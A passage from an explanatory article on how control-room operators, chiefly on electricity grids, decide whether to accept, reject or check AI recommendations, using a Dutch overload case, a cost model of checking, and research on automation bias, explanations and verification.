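# How operators in safety-critical control rooms check, accept and reject AI recommendations

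## Operations centres, operators and automated advice

An operations centre, or control room, is a room from which people monitor and direct a hazardous or vital system in real time. Examples include air traffic control units, emergency dispatch centres, and the control rooms of railways and electricity grids. The operator is the trained specialist on duty, such as a controller or dispatcher, who makes the decisions and is responsible for them. For decades, the computers in these rooms mostly took measurements, displayed them and raised alarms. Newer tools, many of which use artificial intelligence, also recommend actions, which the operator can accept, change or reject.

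People who build advisory tools for control rooms report that operators leave sound recommendations unused. Psychologists who study automation are better known for the opposite finding, that people follow automated advice when it is wrong. A concrete decision can help explain how both can be true.

### An overload on the grid

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage over long distances, and each of its lines can carry only so much power before it overheats. Lines meet at substations, where they connect to metal bars called busbars. A switch called the busbar coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening it splits the substation in two electrically, which reroutes power and may reduce the load on a strained line. This costs almost nothing, whereas the main alternative, redispatch, means paying a power station to change its output. However, rerouting can use up spare capacity,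 which operators need because they try to keep the grid "N-1 secure", meaning that it would survive the loss of any single component.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes an overload in a control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. The account comes from two half-shifts spent observing eight operators. The load on one line rose to 110%, though the forecast had shown no problem. The operator did not intervene yet, but he opened the network map and looked for nearby equipment that might relieve the line. When the load reached 120% and alarms confirmed the problem, he worked out two ways of rerouting the power. He tested each with a contingency study, which calculates the flows after a change and after a further failure. Neither relieved the line enough, and redispatch, which changes how much power producers generate, would have been too slow.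 He decided to isolate a section of the grid, ran another study, and saw that this would clear the overload but sacrifice N-1 security, the grid's ability to withstand the loss of any single component. He arranged for two producers to cut their output only after this stopgap was in place. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared zero production but was generating 70 megawatts.

No AI advised him. Suppose, though, that at 110% a message had recommended opening the coupler at a particular substation.

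He would have brought a good deal of knowledge to that message. Many of TenneT's operators worked at substations before they moved to the control room, and they follow maintenance schedules, weather, electricity prices and phone calls from colleagues as well as the measurements. Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French grid company RTE note in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that an operator can need months of study to learn a different part of the network. The software's data may not include some of what an operator knows, such as that a repair crew is at the substation in question.

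The time available depends on the equipment. According to Elia's *Explanatory Note on "Rules for Coordination and Congestion Management"* (2019), equipment on the Belgian grid can typically tolerate an overload of up to about 115–120% for a quarter of an hour, after which it may suffer physical damage. NERC, which sets reliability standards in North America, gives examples of short-term limits lasting from 15 minutes to four hours. With a quarter-hour limit, the operator has to think, check any recommendation and complete the switching within that time. If the remedy would take longer, Elia's rules require the operator to apply it before any component has failed. This gives the operator more time to think, but the decision then depends on a forecast.

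Switching is quick but takes more than one person. In the Dutch case, the senior operator specified the sequence and passed it to a regional colleague to execute. Even moving a single coupler requires a call to people on site, because switching can endanger maintenance staff nearby. Redispatch also depends on power producers, who in the Netherlands can refuse a request until the grid reaches a state of emergency. Under NERC's *TOP-001-6*, North American power stations must tell the grid operator if they cannot carry out an instruction.

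Operators are accountable if switching goes wrong, and Marot and colleagues treat this as a fixed condition for any future assistant. The operators Koster watched cross-checked both the system's output and their own choice before acting because the responsibility was theirs. Designers of AI assistants have mostly kept responsibility with the operator. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adds a confirmation step to an agent trained to run a grid by itself, expressly to preserve human control and accountability.

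### What the existing tools recommend

TenneT has a tool that recommends changes to substation layouts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room. Its developers, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explain in *GridOptions Tool* that it covers nine substations in one part of the Dutch grid and runs in the evening, when operators review the next day. It calculates the flows for every permitted layout at every time step, discards layouts that break security limits, and searches for daily schedules that balance low line loads against few, simple switching actions. This produces about 20 to 30 schedules per day. Fairly simple schedules often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

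The message at 110% is therefore somewhat more advanced than current practice. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, still judge real-time optimisation impractical for operators, because the number of possible layouts grows very quickly as substations are added. Prototypes have come closer to giving this kind of advice. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents an assistant that monitors the grid and offers a ranked list of switching actions, which the operator can simulate before choosing one. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) develops faster search methods intended to find good solutions within operational time limits.

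GridOptions probably wouldn't have helped much in the Dutch overload either, because it works from forecasts and the forecast was missing 70 megawatts.

### Four stages of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, adopts a broad definition of automation: a device or system that performs by itself a function that a person used to carry out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation into four stages, and the overload affects all of them.

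| Stage | In the overload | What the operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors report the load on each line | Readings |
| Interpreting it | Software compares the load with the limit, or traces the excess to an undeclared plant | An alert, or a diagnosis |
| Choosing an action | Software searches for a substation layout that relieves the line | A recommendation |
| Carrying it out | The system opens the coupler by itself | Notice that the switching is done |

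In Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme, each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. TenneT's control room was highly automated at the first stage and partly automated at the second. The alarm was automatic, but the operator traced the undeclared plant himself by comparing declared schedules with live measurements in several separate programs. The contingency study also belongs to the second stage, even though it helps with a decision, because the operator supplied the idea and the computer worked out its consequences.

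The stage affects how hard the output is to check. An operator can check an overload alert by looking at the load reading. A recommendation to open a coupler is harder to check, because the reading shows only whether there is a problem. The operator must also judge whether opening the coupler would fix it, whether doing so would cause problems elsewhere, and whether a better action is available.

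### Following, rejecting and checking

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for instance by opening the coupler although the maintenance schedule shows that the line meant to take up the load is out of service. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The Dutch episode could have led to an error of omission, because the forecast showed no problem and an operator who relied on it might have noticed nothing until the load reached 120%. The operator in this case noticed the load at 110% and used the extra time to prepare.

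In *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as relying too much on automation, which includes automation bias. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who work with the automation. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. A rejection therefore counts as disuse only if the advice was good, so a count of rejections alone does not measure disuse.

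Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, link misuse of automation to too much trust and disuse to too little. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. With a tool that relies on forecasts, operators with calibrated trust would trust it highly on a day when measurements track the forecast and much less once the two diverge.

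An operator whose trust in a system is well calibrated still doesn't know whether today's recommendation is right. A system that is correct nine times in ten deserves considerable trust but is wrong one time in ten. Checking means establishing, before acting, whether the recommendation is right, using evidence that doesn't come from the system itself. A contingency study run on live measurements is a check, at least where the recommendation came from a forecast, but a confidence score or a restated reason from the same software is not. Checking takes time and attention and delays action, so an operator with a quarter of an hour can sensibly skip a check if the delay would do more harm than the mistake the check might catch.

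### Why experts might reject good advice

Marot and colleagues raise both worries in the same paper. They observe that existing tools ignore operators' experience and preferred way of thinking, which limits how far operators accept them. They also warn that persuasive recommendations could lead operators to rely on the system until their expertise fades. Meanwhile, the advice goes largely unused. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes grid companies' use of substation switching against congestion as minimal, even though the method is cheap and the idea dates from the 1980s.

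Some of that reluctance is good judgement. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed switching plans to European grid operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The answers yielded constraints that research had not sufficiently considered, including avoiding new overloads elsewhere, keeping voltages safe, limiting the number of switching actions and coordinating with neighbouring grids. These refusals would have looked like mistakes if judged by the optimiser's own objective.

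For the advice that really was good, there are six rival explanations, and they call for different remedies.

One explanation is that operators have no means of checking. Someone who cannot test a recommendation in the time available has to accept or reject it whole, and a person who will answer for the result has reason to reject it. Viebahn and colleagues encountered a similar problem. A new set of schedules every day risked overloading the operators, who needed to understand each one thoroughly before using it. TenneT's first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the developers planned to revise perhaps once a month after going through new schedules with the operators. This moves much of the checking to a time when operators are under less pressure. Unlike most of the other explanations, this one could account for operators accepting bad advice as well as rejecting good advice,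 since an operator who can't check may do either. If it is right, a check that operators have time to make should raise acceptance of good recommendations and lower acceptance of bad ones.

False alarms are an older explanation for why operators reject automated advice. Parasuraman and Riley named them as a common cause of disuse. When most alerts are false, people stop responding, even to real ones. On this account, operators reject alerts because so many have been false, and the remedy is to reduce false alarms.

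Operators may also reject a recommendation because they prefer a different method. TenneT's operators like to keep every busbar coupler closed all day if feasible, so they are less likely to accept a schedule that opens two of them, even when the calculations show it is better. An operator with this preference could check the recommendation, agree that it would work, and still do something else, so more checking tools would make little difference.

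Advice may also go unread if it arrives during an overload. Koster found that operators then sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loads, and that further information about longer-term matters got in their way. This effect is hard to separate from the effort of checking advice, since most of that effort is time. It is also unclear whether time pressure makes operators more or less likely to use advice, because research that Koster reviews found people relying more on AI suggestions when they were short of time.

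Fear of blame could lead operators to reject recommendations even when they are easy to check. An operator who accepts an unusual recommendation that fails can be blamed for trusting a machine, while one who follows the standard procedure can cite it in their defence. Koster borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it. But fear of blame is also a reason to check recommendations, as TenneT's operators did, so the first explanation may account for part of its effect.

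The last of the six possible reasons for rejecting a recommendation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a person's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. It is the easiest reason to allege and to confuse with the others, because an operator who rejects a recommendation for any of the other five also appears to dislike machine advice. A clean test gives operators identical advice and identical means of checking it, and varies only whether they believe the advice came from a colleague or a machine.

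## Theory of accepting, rejecting and checking advice

An operator who receives a recommendation can accept it, reject it or check it first. The sensible choice depends on the chance p that the recommendation is right, the gain B from following it when it is right, the loss C from following it when it is wrong, and the loss V in time, attention and delay from checking it. V is in the same units as B and C. Rejection counts as 0, because the operator then does what they would have done without the advice, and B and C are measured against that.

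### The basic model

Accepting without a check brings B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero only if p is greater than C/(B + C).

Assume for now that a check always reveals whether the recommendation is right. The operator pays V every time, follows the right recommendations and drops the wrong ones. Checking is then worth

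pB − V

Suppose an AI recommends opening a busbar coupler. Following the recommendation saves 10 units of redispatch costs if it is right and causes a second overload costing 90 if it is wrong. It is right 85% of the time, and a contingency study to check it costs 2. Accepting it unchecked is worth 8.5 − 13.5 = −5 on average, rejecting it is worth 0, and checking it is worth 8.5 − 2 = 6.5. With these stakes, unchecked advice is worth following only if it is right more than 90% of the time. An operator should therefore check this recommendation if they can run the study and reject it if they can't.

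If the study would use up most of the time available, so that V is 10 instead of 2, checking is no longer worthwhile. Whether the operator should accept or reject the advice then depends on C, as the table shows for losses of 90 and 30.

| Loss if wrong (C) | Accept unchecked | Reject | Check at a cost of 2 | Check at a cost of 10 | Best choice if checking costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −5 | 0 | 6.5 | −1.5 | Reject |
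| 30 | 4 | 0 | 6.5 | −1.5 | Accept unchecked |

If advice is hard to check, operators reject it when mistakes have serious consequences and rely on it too much when the consequences are milder, even if their character and attitude to machines stay the same.

More generally, checking beats rejecting when p is above V/B, and it beats accepting when p is below 1 − V/C. With the original numbers, checking is worthwhile when p is between 20% and about 98%. This range shrinks as V rises and disappears once V passes BC/(B + C), which is 9 in the example. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) similarly advises doctors to withhold treatment when disease is unlikely, to treat without a test when it is very likely, and to test in between.

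Inaccurate advice can still be useful if it is easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but lets its users see at once whether it is right. A person who would classify 80% of images correctly alone would reach 82% with it, and a person who would classify 50% correctly would reach 55%.

The operator's own plan also matters, since B is the gain over that plan. An expert who already has a remedy nearly as good might gain only 2 from the coupler recommendation. At 85% accuracy the expected gain is then 1.7, which is less than the 2 subtracted for checking. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

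The model also makes mistakes harder to count. A reviewer who knows how each case turned out would find that the operator in the top row of the table had wrongly rejected 85% of the recommendations, and that the operator in the bottom row had followed bad advice 15% of the time, even though both made the best choice open to them. Fok and Weld call the reviewer's standard "outcome-graded" reliance. They prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, based on whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right, given what anyone could know at the time.

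### Checks that miss errors

Real checks are imperfect. If a check catches a share d of the wrong recommendations, and never condemns a right one, it is worth

pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)C − V

With the original stakes, and after deducting 2 for checking, a check that catches 90% of errors has an expected value of 5.15. If it catches only half of them, the expected value is −0.25, slightly worse than rejecting the advice without reading it.

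*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of check: a quick test of one necessary condition, a full recomputation, and a superficial judgement of plausibility. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies in control rooms. An operator can quickly confirm that a switching plan respects the limit on one line, but this rules out only one kind of error. A contingency study rules out many more. If the operator judges the plan only by whether it looks familiar, it may still be wrong.

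Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a fuller model in which workers choose how much effort to put into checking, and each further bit of effort is more burdensome and reveals less. They apply it to one clinician's diagnoses from 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert panel on 17 cases. The AI matched it on 14. The clinician using the AI matched it on 15 and took about two-thirds as long as when working alone. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that checking took up most of the clinician's time and caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The estimate rests on the one-case difference between 14 and 15, so it does little more than illustrate the method.

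A check can also fail because it uses the same faulty data as the recommendation. In the Dutch overload, a contingency study run on the faulty forecast would have repeated its error, even if the study's physical model was accurate. Suppose 60% of wrong recommendations come from bad data that the check shares, and the check catches all the rest. The check's value in the worked example then falls from 6.5 to −1.6. A recommendation that passes has about a 90% chance of being right, which is barely enough to act on, but an operator who believes the check is independent will feel certain that the recommendation is right.

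### The odds in this case

So far p has been a known number, but an operator usually has only an average, such as a supplier's accuracy figure, which may be badly wrong for the case in hand. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reports an extreme example from tests of AI on office work in regulated firms, where one model scored 0.927 across all tasks but 0.319 on reconciling accounts. If accepting a correct output gains 10 and accepting a wrong one loses 90, a user who went by the overall score would accept the model's output and expect an average gain of 2.7 each time, but would lose an average of about 58 each time on reconciliation.

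Experience can correct for this. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure in general but override it in snow. A grid operator who knows that a repair crew is at the substation has a lower p for that recommendation than the supplier's figure suggests, and may be right to reject it without any calculation.

The gap between a system's accuracy and the chance that it is right in a given case is particularly large for rare events. For an alert, p is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the base rate r (how often the event occurs), the sensitivity s (the share of real events that trigger an alert) and the false alarm rate f (the share of cases without the event that trigger one).

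PPV = sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% monitors 100,000 situations, of which 100 are dangerous. It raises 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so its PPV is 9%, although it classifies 99% of situations correctly. Perfect sensitivity would add only one correct alert, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the PPV to about 50%. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) traces this argument in computer security to Axelsson, who pointed out in 2000 that because attacks are so rare, a detector must be extraordinarily accurate to be useful. Emergency dispatch has the same problem, since few callers are reporting a cardiac arrest. The discussion of the Copenhagen trial gives its alert figures.

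An alert with a low PPV can still be worth checking. Missing a real emergency usually does far more harm than responding to a false one, so let B be 90 and C be 10. At a PPV of 9%, responding without checking has an expected value of about −1, but checking first raises it to about 6, even after subtracting 2 for the effort of the check. Ignoring such alerts is sensible only if each check takes too much effort, or if there are so many alerts that checking them crowds out other work. So when operators reject alerts because most are false, the effort of checking is part of the explanation.

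### Blame and the moral crumple zone

An operator's own C may differ from the organisation's. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term that Koster borrows for operators who absorb the blame. The term comes from the part of a car that takes the force of a crash, and Elish argues that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the substitute they used was misleading. Early newspaper reports still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

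Suppose that a wrong switching action causes the grid company a loss of 30, but the operator counts the loss as 90 because of the blame. If the loss from checking is 10, the company would want the operator to accept the recommendation, but the operator will reject it. If the loss from a perfect check is only 2, both want the operator to check, because the operator then never follows wrong advice and C, the loss from a wrong action, no longer adds to either side's expected loss.

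The size of C relative to B is what matters. A grid operator may gain almost nothing personally from cheaper redispatch, which is another reason to be cautious. But unequal stakes can also make workers less careful. Huang and colleagues assume that the institution has a larger stake in success than the worker does, once it has discounted the worker's effort, and in their model some workers then skip checks that the institution would have wanted.

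Operators may also be blamed for rejecting good advice. If an operator expects a penalty of 20 for ignoring a recommendation that proves right, the accuracy needed for acceptance falls from 90% to 75%, and accepting advice that is 85% accurate becomes the safer choice for the operator. Fear of blame can therefore lead operators to accept or reject advice, depending on which mistake they expect an inquiry to punish.

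Elish's cases don't settle this, because they concern how the press and public assign blame after accidents, mostly in America, and not how operators act when they anticipate blame. Operators aren't always blamed, either. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process plants, thought that checking might be impossible, and concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Bainbridge reasoned that engineers automate a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator. If they can specify the decision fully, the computer will also make it faster, consider more factors and apply its criteria more exactly, so the operator can't verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether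 the result looks acceptable. But if people's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

In the model's terms, either V is enormous or d is close to zero. Automation may also raise V over time. Bainbridge observed that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that operators need time to build a picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A grid operator who had left the network to an optimiser might need that long before they could begin checking, and the overload may allow only 15 minutes in total.

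Bainbridge's argument overlooks that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. To relieve an overloaded line, an optimiser may have to search an enormous number of substation layouts, but a contingency study has to test only the one the optimiser recommends. If the layout passes, the operator knows that it is safe and relieves the line, but not whether a better one exists. Bainbridge's argument still holds for finding the best layout, though that may not matter to an operator who only needs a remedy that works.

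The computer is also better only on average. It can make better decisions than the operator over a year and still be wrong today about a substation where people are working. The argument also concerns real-time decisions, and TenneT's fixed shortlist of switching schedules avoided part of the problem by letting operators study the options in advance.

Bainbridge's remedy was to have the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even where these are not the most efficient. Easier checking can outweigh the lost efficiency. If C is 90 and checking subtracts 10 from its value, the coupler recommendation is worth nothing, because the operator should reject it. A simpler method whose right answers gain 7 instead of 10 would be worth 3.95 if checking subtracts only 2.

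### Explanations and the effort of checking

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. They use the example of a maze. If a system says only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check it. If the system draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

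Most explanations don't show whether a recommendation is right. A common type lists the inputs that most influenced the output. It might tell a grid operator that the load on a certain line weighed heavily in a recommendation to open a coupler, without showing whether opening it would relieve that line. A system can also reach a wrong answer for plausible reasons, or a right answer for bad ones. Fok and Weld think it matters little, at least for a single decision, whether an explanation faithfully describes the system's reasoning. A proof that the answer is right is enough, however the system found it.

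Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons from earlier research and note whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judge that the AI's explanation let people verify its recommendation in five of the comparisons, and in all five the team did better. The team did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score.

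Such a clean split warrants some caution, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, where answers are plainly right or wrong, so the type of task might account for the result as well as the explanation does. Fok and Weld concede that a drawn route can prove only that a maze has an exit, since a route that hits a wall doesn't show that there is none. They also expect that a single route would help little in deciding which of three exits is nearest, whereas the shortest route to each exit would help a lot. Grid operators choosing between remedies face a similar comparison, which is why some designs meant to reduce the effort of checking show several options.

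Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the role of effort more directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They see over-reliance as a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort and reward of doing a task themselves or checking the AI against the ease of accepting its answer. In five studies, 731 people recruited online chose among four possible exits from a maze with help from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilots.

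Drawing the AI's route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. It made no clear difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in medium ones, where they had expected it to help. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than a drawn line, and people given them accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. When the line changed colour after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

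The bonus result is the best evidence for weighing, because the bonus changed the value of a correct answer without changing the maze. The result for medium mazes shows a weakness in the account. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that those mazes may not have been hard enough, but an account that can set the level of effort after the results are known can fit almost any result. Their final study partly answers this objection by measuring how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. People gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for drawn routes than for written directions.

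These experiments don't show why experts reject advice. They mainly measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not how often they rejected right ones. Solving the mazes required no expertise, a correct answer earned a bonus of at most 50 cents, and the explanations accurately showed the AI's errors.

### Do people weigh costs this way?

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides some of the clearest contrary evidence. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In some conditions, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so answering made sense only if the person had at least an even chance of being right.

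In the first experiment with these payments, people without AI declined 21% of the time, compared with 2% for people who could consult it. Those with AI were right on only 17% of questions but were about twice as confident as those without it. In a later experiment, participants were reminded of the payments before every question. The reminders raised the rate of declining among those with AI from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among those without it.

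These people may have weighed the odds, as the model assumes, but had p wrong. If they believed that the AI was usually right, accepting its answer was the best choice. They also asked for its advice less often when money was at stake. But the model doesn't explain how people estimate p, so it can't explain why they got it wrong. Misjudging the AI also doesn't explain why people without AI answered about four in five questions when they were paid for accuracy, although well under half of their answers were right.

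If every alarm looks alike and nobody can check them, the best policy is to respond to all of them or to none, depending on whether p clears the threshold. In research on alarms, people tend instead to match their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly three-quarters of alarms that are right three-quarters of the time. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* studied this in 138 undergraduates who had to deal with alarms while performing a demanding task. If missing a real alarm is as bad as answering a false one, matching at 75% gives the right response 62.5% of the time, against 75% for always responding. An average response rate that matches reliability doesn't show that individuals match, since some people may respond to everything and others to very little. If individuals do match, making an alarm more reliable will raise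 their response rate gradually instead of switching it suddenly at a threshold.

*Dual processing model of medical decision-making* notes that people often depart from the choice with the highest expected value to avoid regretting a decision. C can include this anticipated regret as well as blame, but unless someone measures the regret separately, any rejection can be explained by assuming a large enough C.

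Operators also pick up habits from their colleagues, which a model of one person's decision leaves out. In the simulations of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people copied the unchecked use of AI they saw around them. Making checks easier did not by itself reduce the resulting harm, but making other people's checking visible did. These results are about simulated workers, but they suggest that control room operators might not use even a quick and reliable check if nobody else on the shift does.

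## Systems that propose a decision and systems that help check one

The effort needed to check a recommendation depends partly on the tool that delivers it. A proposing system gives the operator a finished decision to accept or reject. Checking support gives the operator displays, calculations or comparisons for testing a decision, whoever proposed it. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes a similar difference in the direction of reasoning. An operator who receives a finished answer has to reason backward from it to work out whether it fits the situation, while an operator who receives support along the way reasons forward from the situation to an answer. Reasoning backward gives the operator the extra task of reviewing a decision they had no part in.

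### One overload, two tools

In the example of the line loaded to 110% of its limit, a proposing system might display a message recommending that the operator open the coupler at a certain substation to reduce the load to 92%. The operator can check the 110% against their own reading in seconds, which would expose a system working from old data. But the 92% is a prediction, and the message gives the operator no way to check it. The operator has to trust that the system's model of the grid matches the real grid, that the grid would survive a further failure after the switching, and that nothing outside the system's data rules out the action.

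The operator could instead get no message, only a map of the network on which they can simulate opening any coupler and see the resulting flows. They can then check the 92% themselves, along with the load on every nearby line. They still have to trust the measurements and the simulator's equations, and they have to think of trying that coupler.

Operators have the same few minutes to use either kind of system. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define a "Last Time To Decide" for every action, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a power line can withstand an overload for 15 minutes, and the phone calls and switching take five, the operator must decide within ten. If simulating a plan and reading the results takes three minutes, the operator can test three plans. An operator who starts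 from a good proposal needs only one test. For slower remedies, the last time to decide may pass before the alarm sounds. Marot and colleagues point out that starting up production can take a few hours.

An operator who receives a recommendation and also has a simulator to test it is using both designs at once, so the distinction is one of degree. Some prototypes list performance indicators beside each suggestion. These indicators help the operator check the suggestion only if they come from a separate calculation. A display meant to support checking also makes part of the decision if it hides unsuitable options, and the operator has to trust that it hid the right ones.

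### Recalculation by an independent model

Grid operators' standard check is a power-flow study, which takes a layout of the grid, holds production and demand fixed, and calculates how much power each line would carry. In the simpler version, called DC, the flow between substations i and j is

flow = (θi − θj) / x

Here θ is the voltage's phase angle, which is how far its alternating cycle runs ahead of or behind a common reference, and x is the line's reactance, which opposes the flow. A computer solves these linear equations very quickly, but they assume that voltages stay near their normal level. The full version, called AC, calculates the voltages too. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's electricity system operator NESO, reports that DC results are typically within 1–2% of AC results but can be off by up to about 25%. On a network the size of Britain's, the AC calculation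 takes 18 times as long as the DC one.

The gap matters most when the grid is under strain. A line's heating depends on the current it carries, and delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. If the DC study puts a line at 97% of its limit but the voltage has fallen by 5%, the line is at about 102%. Many optimisers therefore search with DC and then test the result with AC, an approach NESO considers mature.

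The computer tests whether a layout is N-1 secure by repeating the calculation with each element removed in turn. A grid with 1,000 lines and transformers needs 1,001 calculations, including one for the intact grid. A pass means that no single loss would overload anything, provided the data are right. It doesn't cover two losses at once, the large swings that can follow a fault within seconds, or short-circuit currents, which each need a separate study. NESO interviewed six vendors and nine grid companies and found no optimiser that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits together automatically, accurately and at scale. For the largest networks with many constraints, calculations took 2–15 minutes, which could be all the time operators have to clear an overload.

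Most vendors build their own copy of the network model, separate from the control room's, so a study in the control room's model can catch mistakes in the vendor's copy. This independence also has a drawback. The two copies may differ for trivial reasons, such as a switch recorded as open in one and closed in the other, and the operator then has to find out which is wrong. Aligning the copies, which NESO regards as essential, removes these trivial differences but also makes the check less independent.

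A proposal also needs to be recalculated when an operator accepts only part of it. NESO warns that an optimal set of switching actions works only as a set. If an operator rejects one action out of three, the predicted benefit no longer applies to the remaining two.

### Constraints that only operators know

A grid layout can pass every power-flow test and still be unusable. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the constraints on switching and marks which ones an optimiser can include directly. The table shows some of these constraints and adds how each one can be tested.

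| Constraint | Can the optimiser include it directly? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Current and voltage limits, including after a failure | Yes | Power-flow study |
| Limits on neighbouring grids | Yes | Power-flow study, with the neighbours' data |
| Scheduled equipment outages | Yes | Maintenance schedule |
| Short-circuit currents and stability | No | Separate specialised studies |
| Order of the switching steps | No | A study of each intermediate layout |
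| Availability of operators and maintenance staff | No | Asking them |
| Wear on switches | No | Judgement |
| Fit with switching planned for later | No | Operators' and planners' knowledge |

Optimisers leave out constraints for different reasons. They leave out staff availability largely because they lack the data. They include scheduled outages because somebody has entered them in a database, and with a good enough staff rota they could include availability too. Wear is harder to include because someone has to decide how much saving justifies another operation of an ageing switch, and simulation can't settle that.

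Gardner and colleagues built a prototype that lets an operator confirm, edit, add or forbid switching actions and then rerun the optimiser. They demonstrated it on a 12-hour period in a model of the German grid with 120 nodes. The optimiser's first schedule cut the combined penalty for redispatch and lost renewable power by 47.3%, but it took 76 switching actions, which the researchers did not expect grid operators to accept. For most of the last seven hours, the schedule alternated between two layouts. Fixing either layout and rerunning the calculation worsened the result by at most 0.5%, so alternating between them had almost no benefit. The researchers then kept one of these layouts throughout and edited a substation in another, which left ten switching actions and a result only 0.2% worse than the original.

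An operator who could only accept or reject would probably have rejected the first schedule and lost nearly all of the saving. In a log of decisions, the rejection would look like distrust of the optimiser. However, the demonstration used a model grid rather than operators on duty, and the prototype couldn't yet display flows after the worst single failure, so a real operator would have needed another tool to check those.

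### Displays of permitted actions

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart en route. Suppose one aircraft is flying north at 480 knots. Another is 40 miles further north and 44 miles to the east, flying west at the same speed. If Δp is the position of the first aircraft relative to the second and Δv is its relative velocity, the time until they are closest and their distance at that moment are

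t = −(Δp · Δv) / |Δv|²

d = |Δp × Δv| / |Δv|

These aircraft would pass 2.8 miles apart in a little over five minutes. A controller would have to try one new heading or speed after another to find a solution this way.

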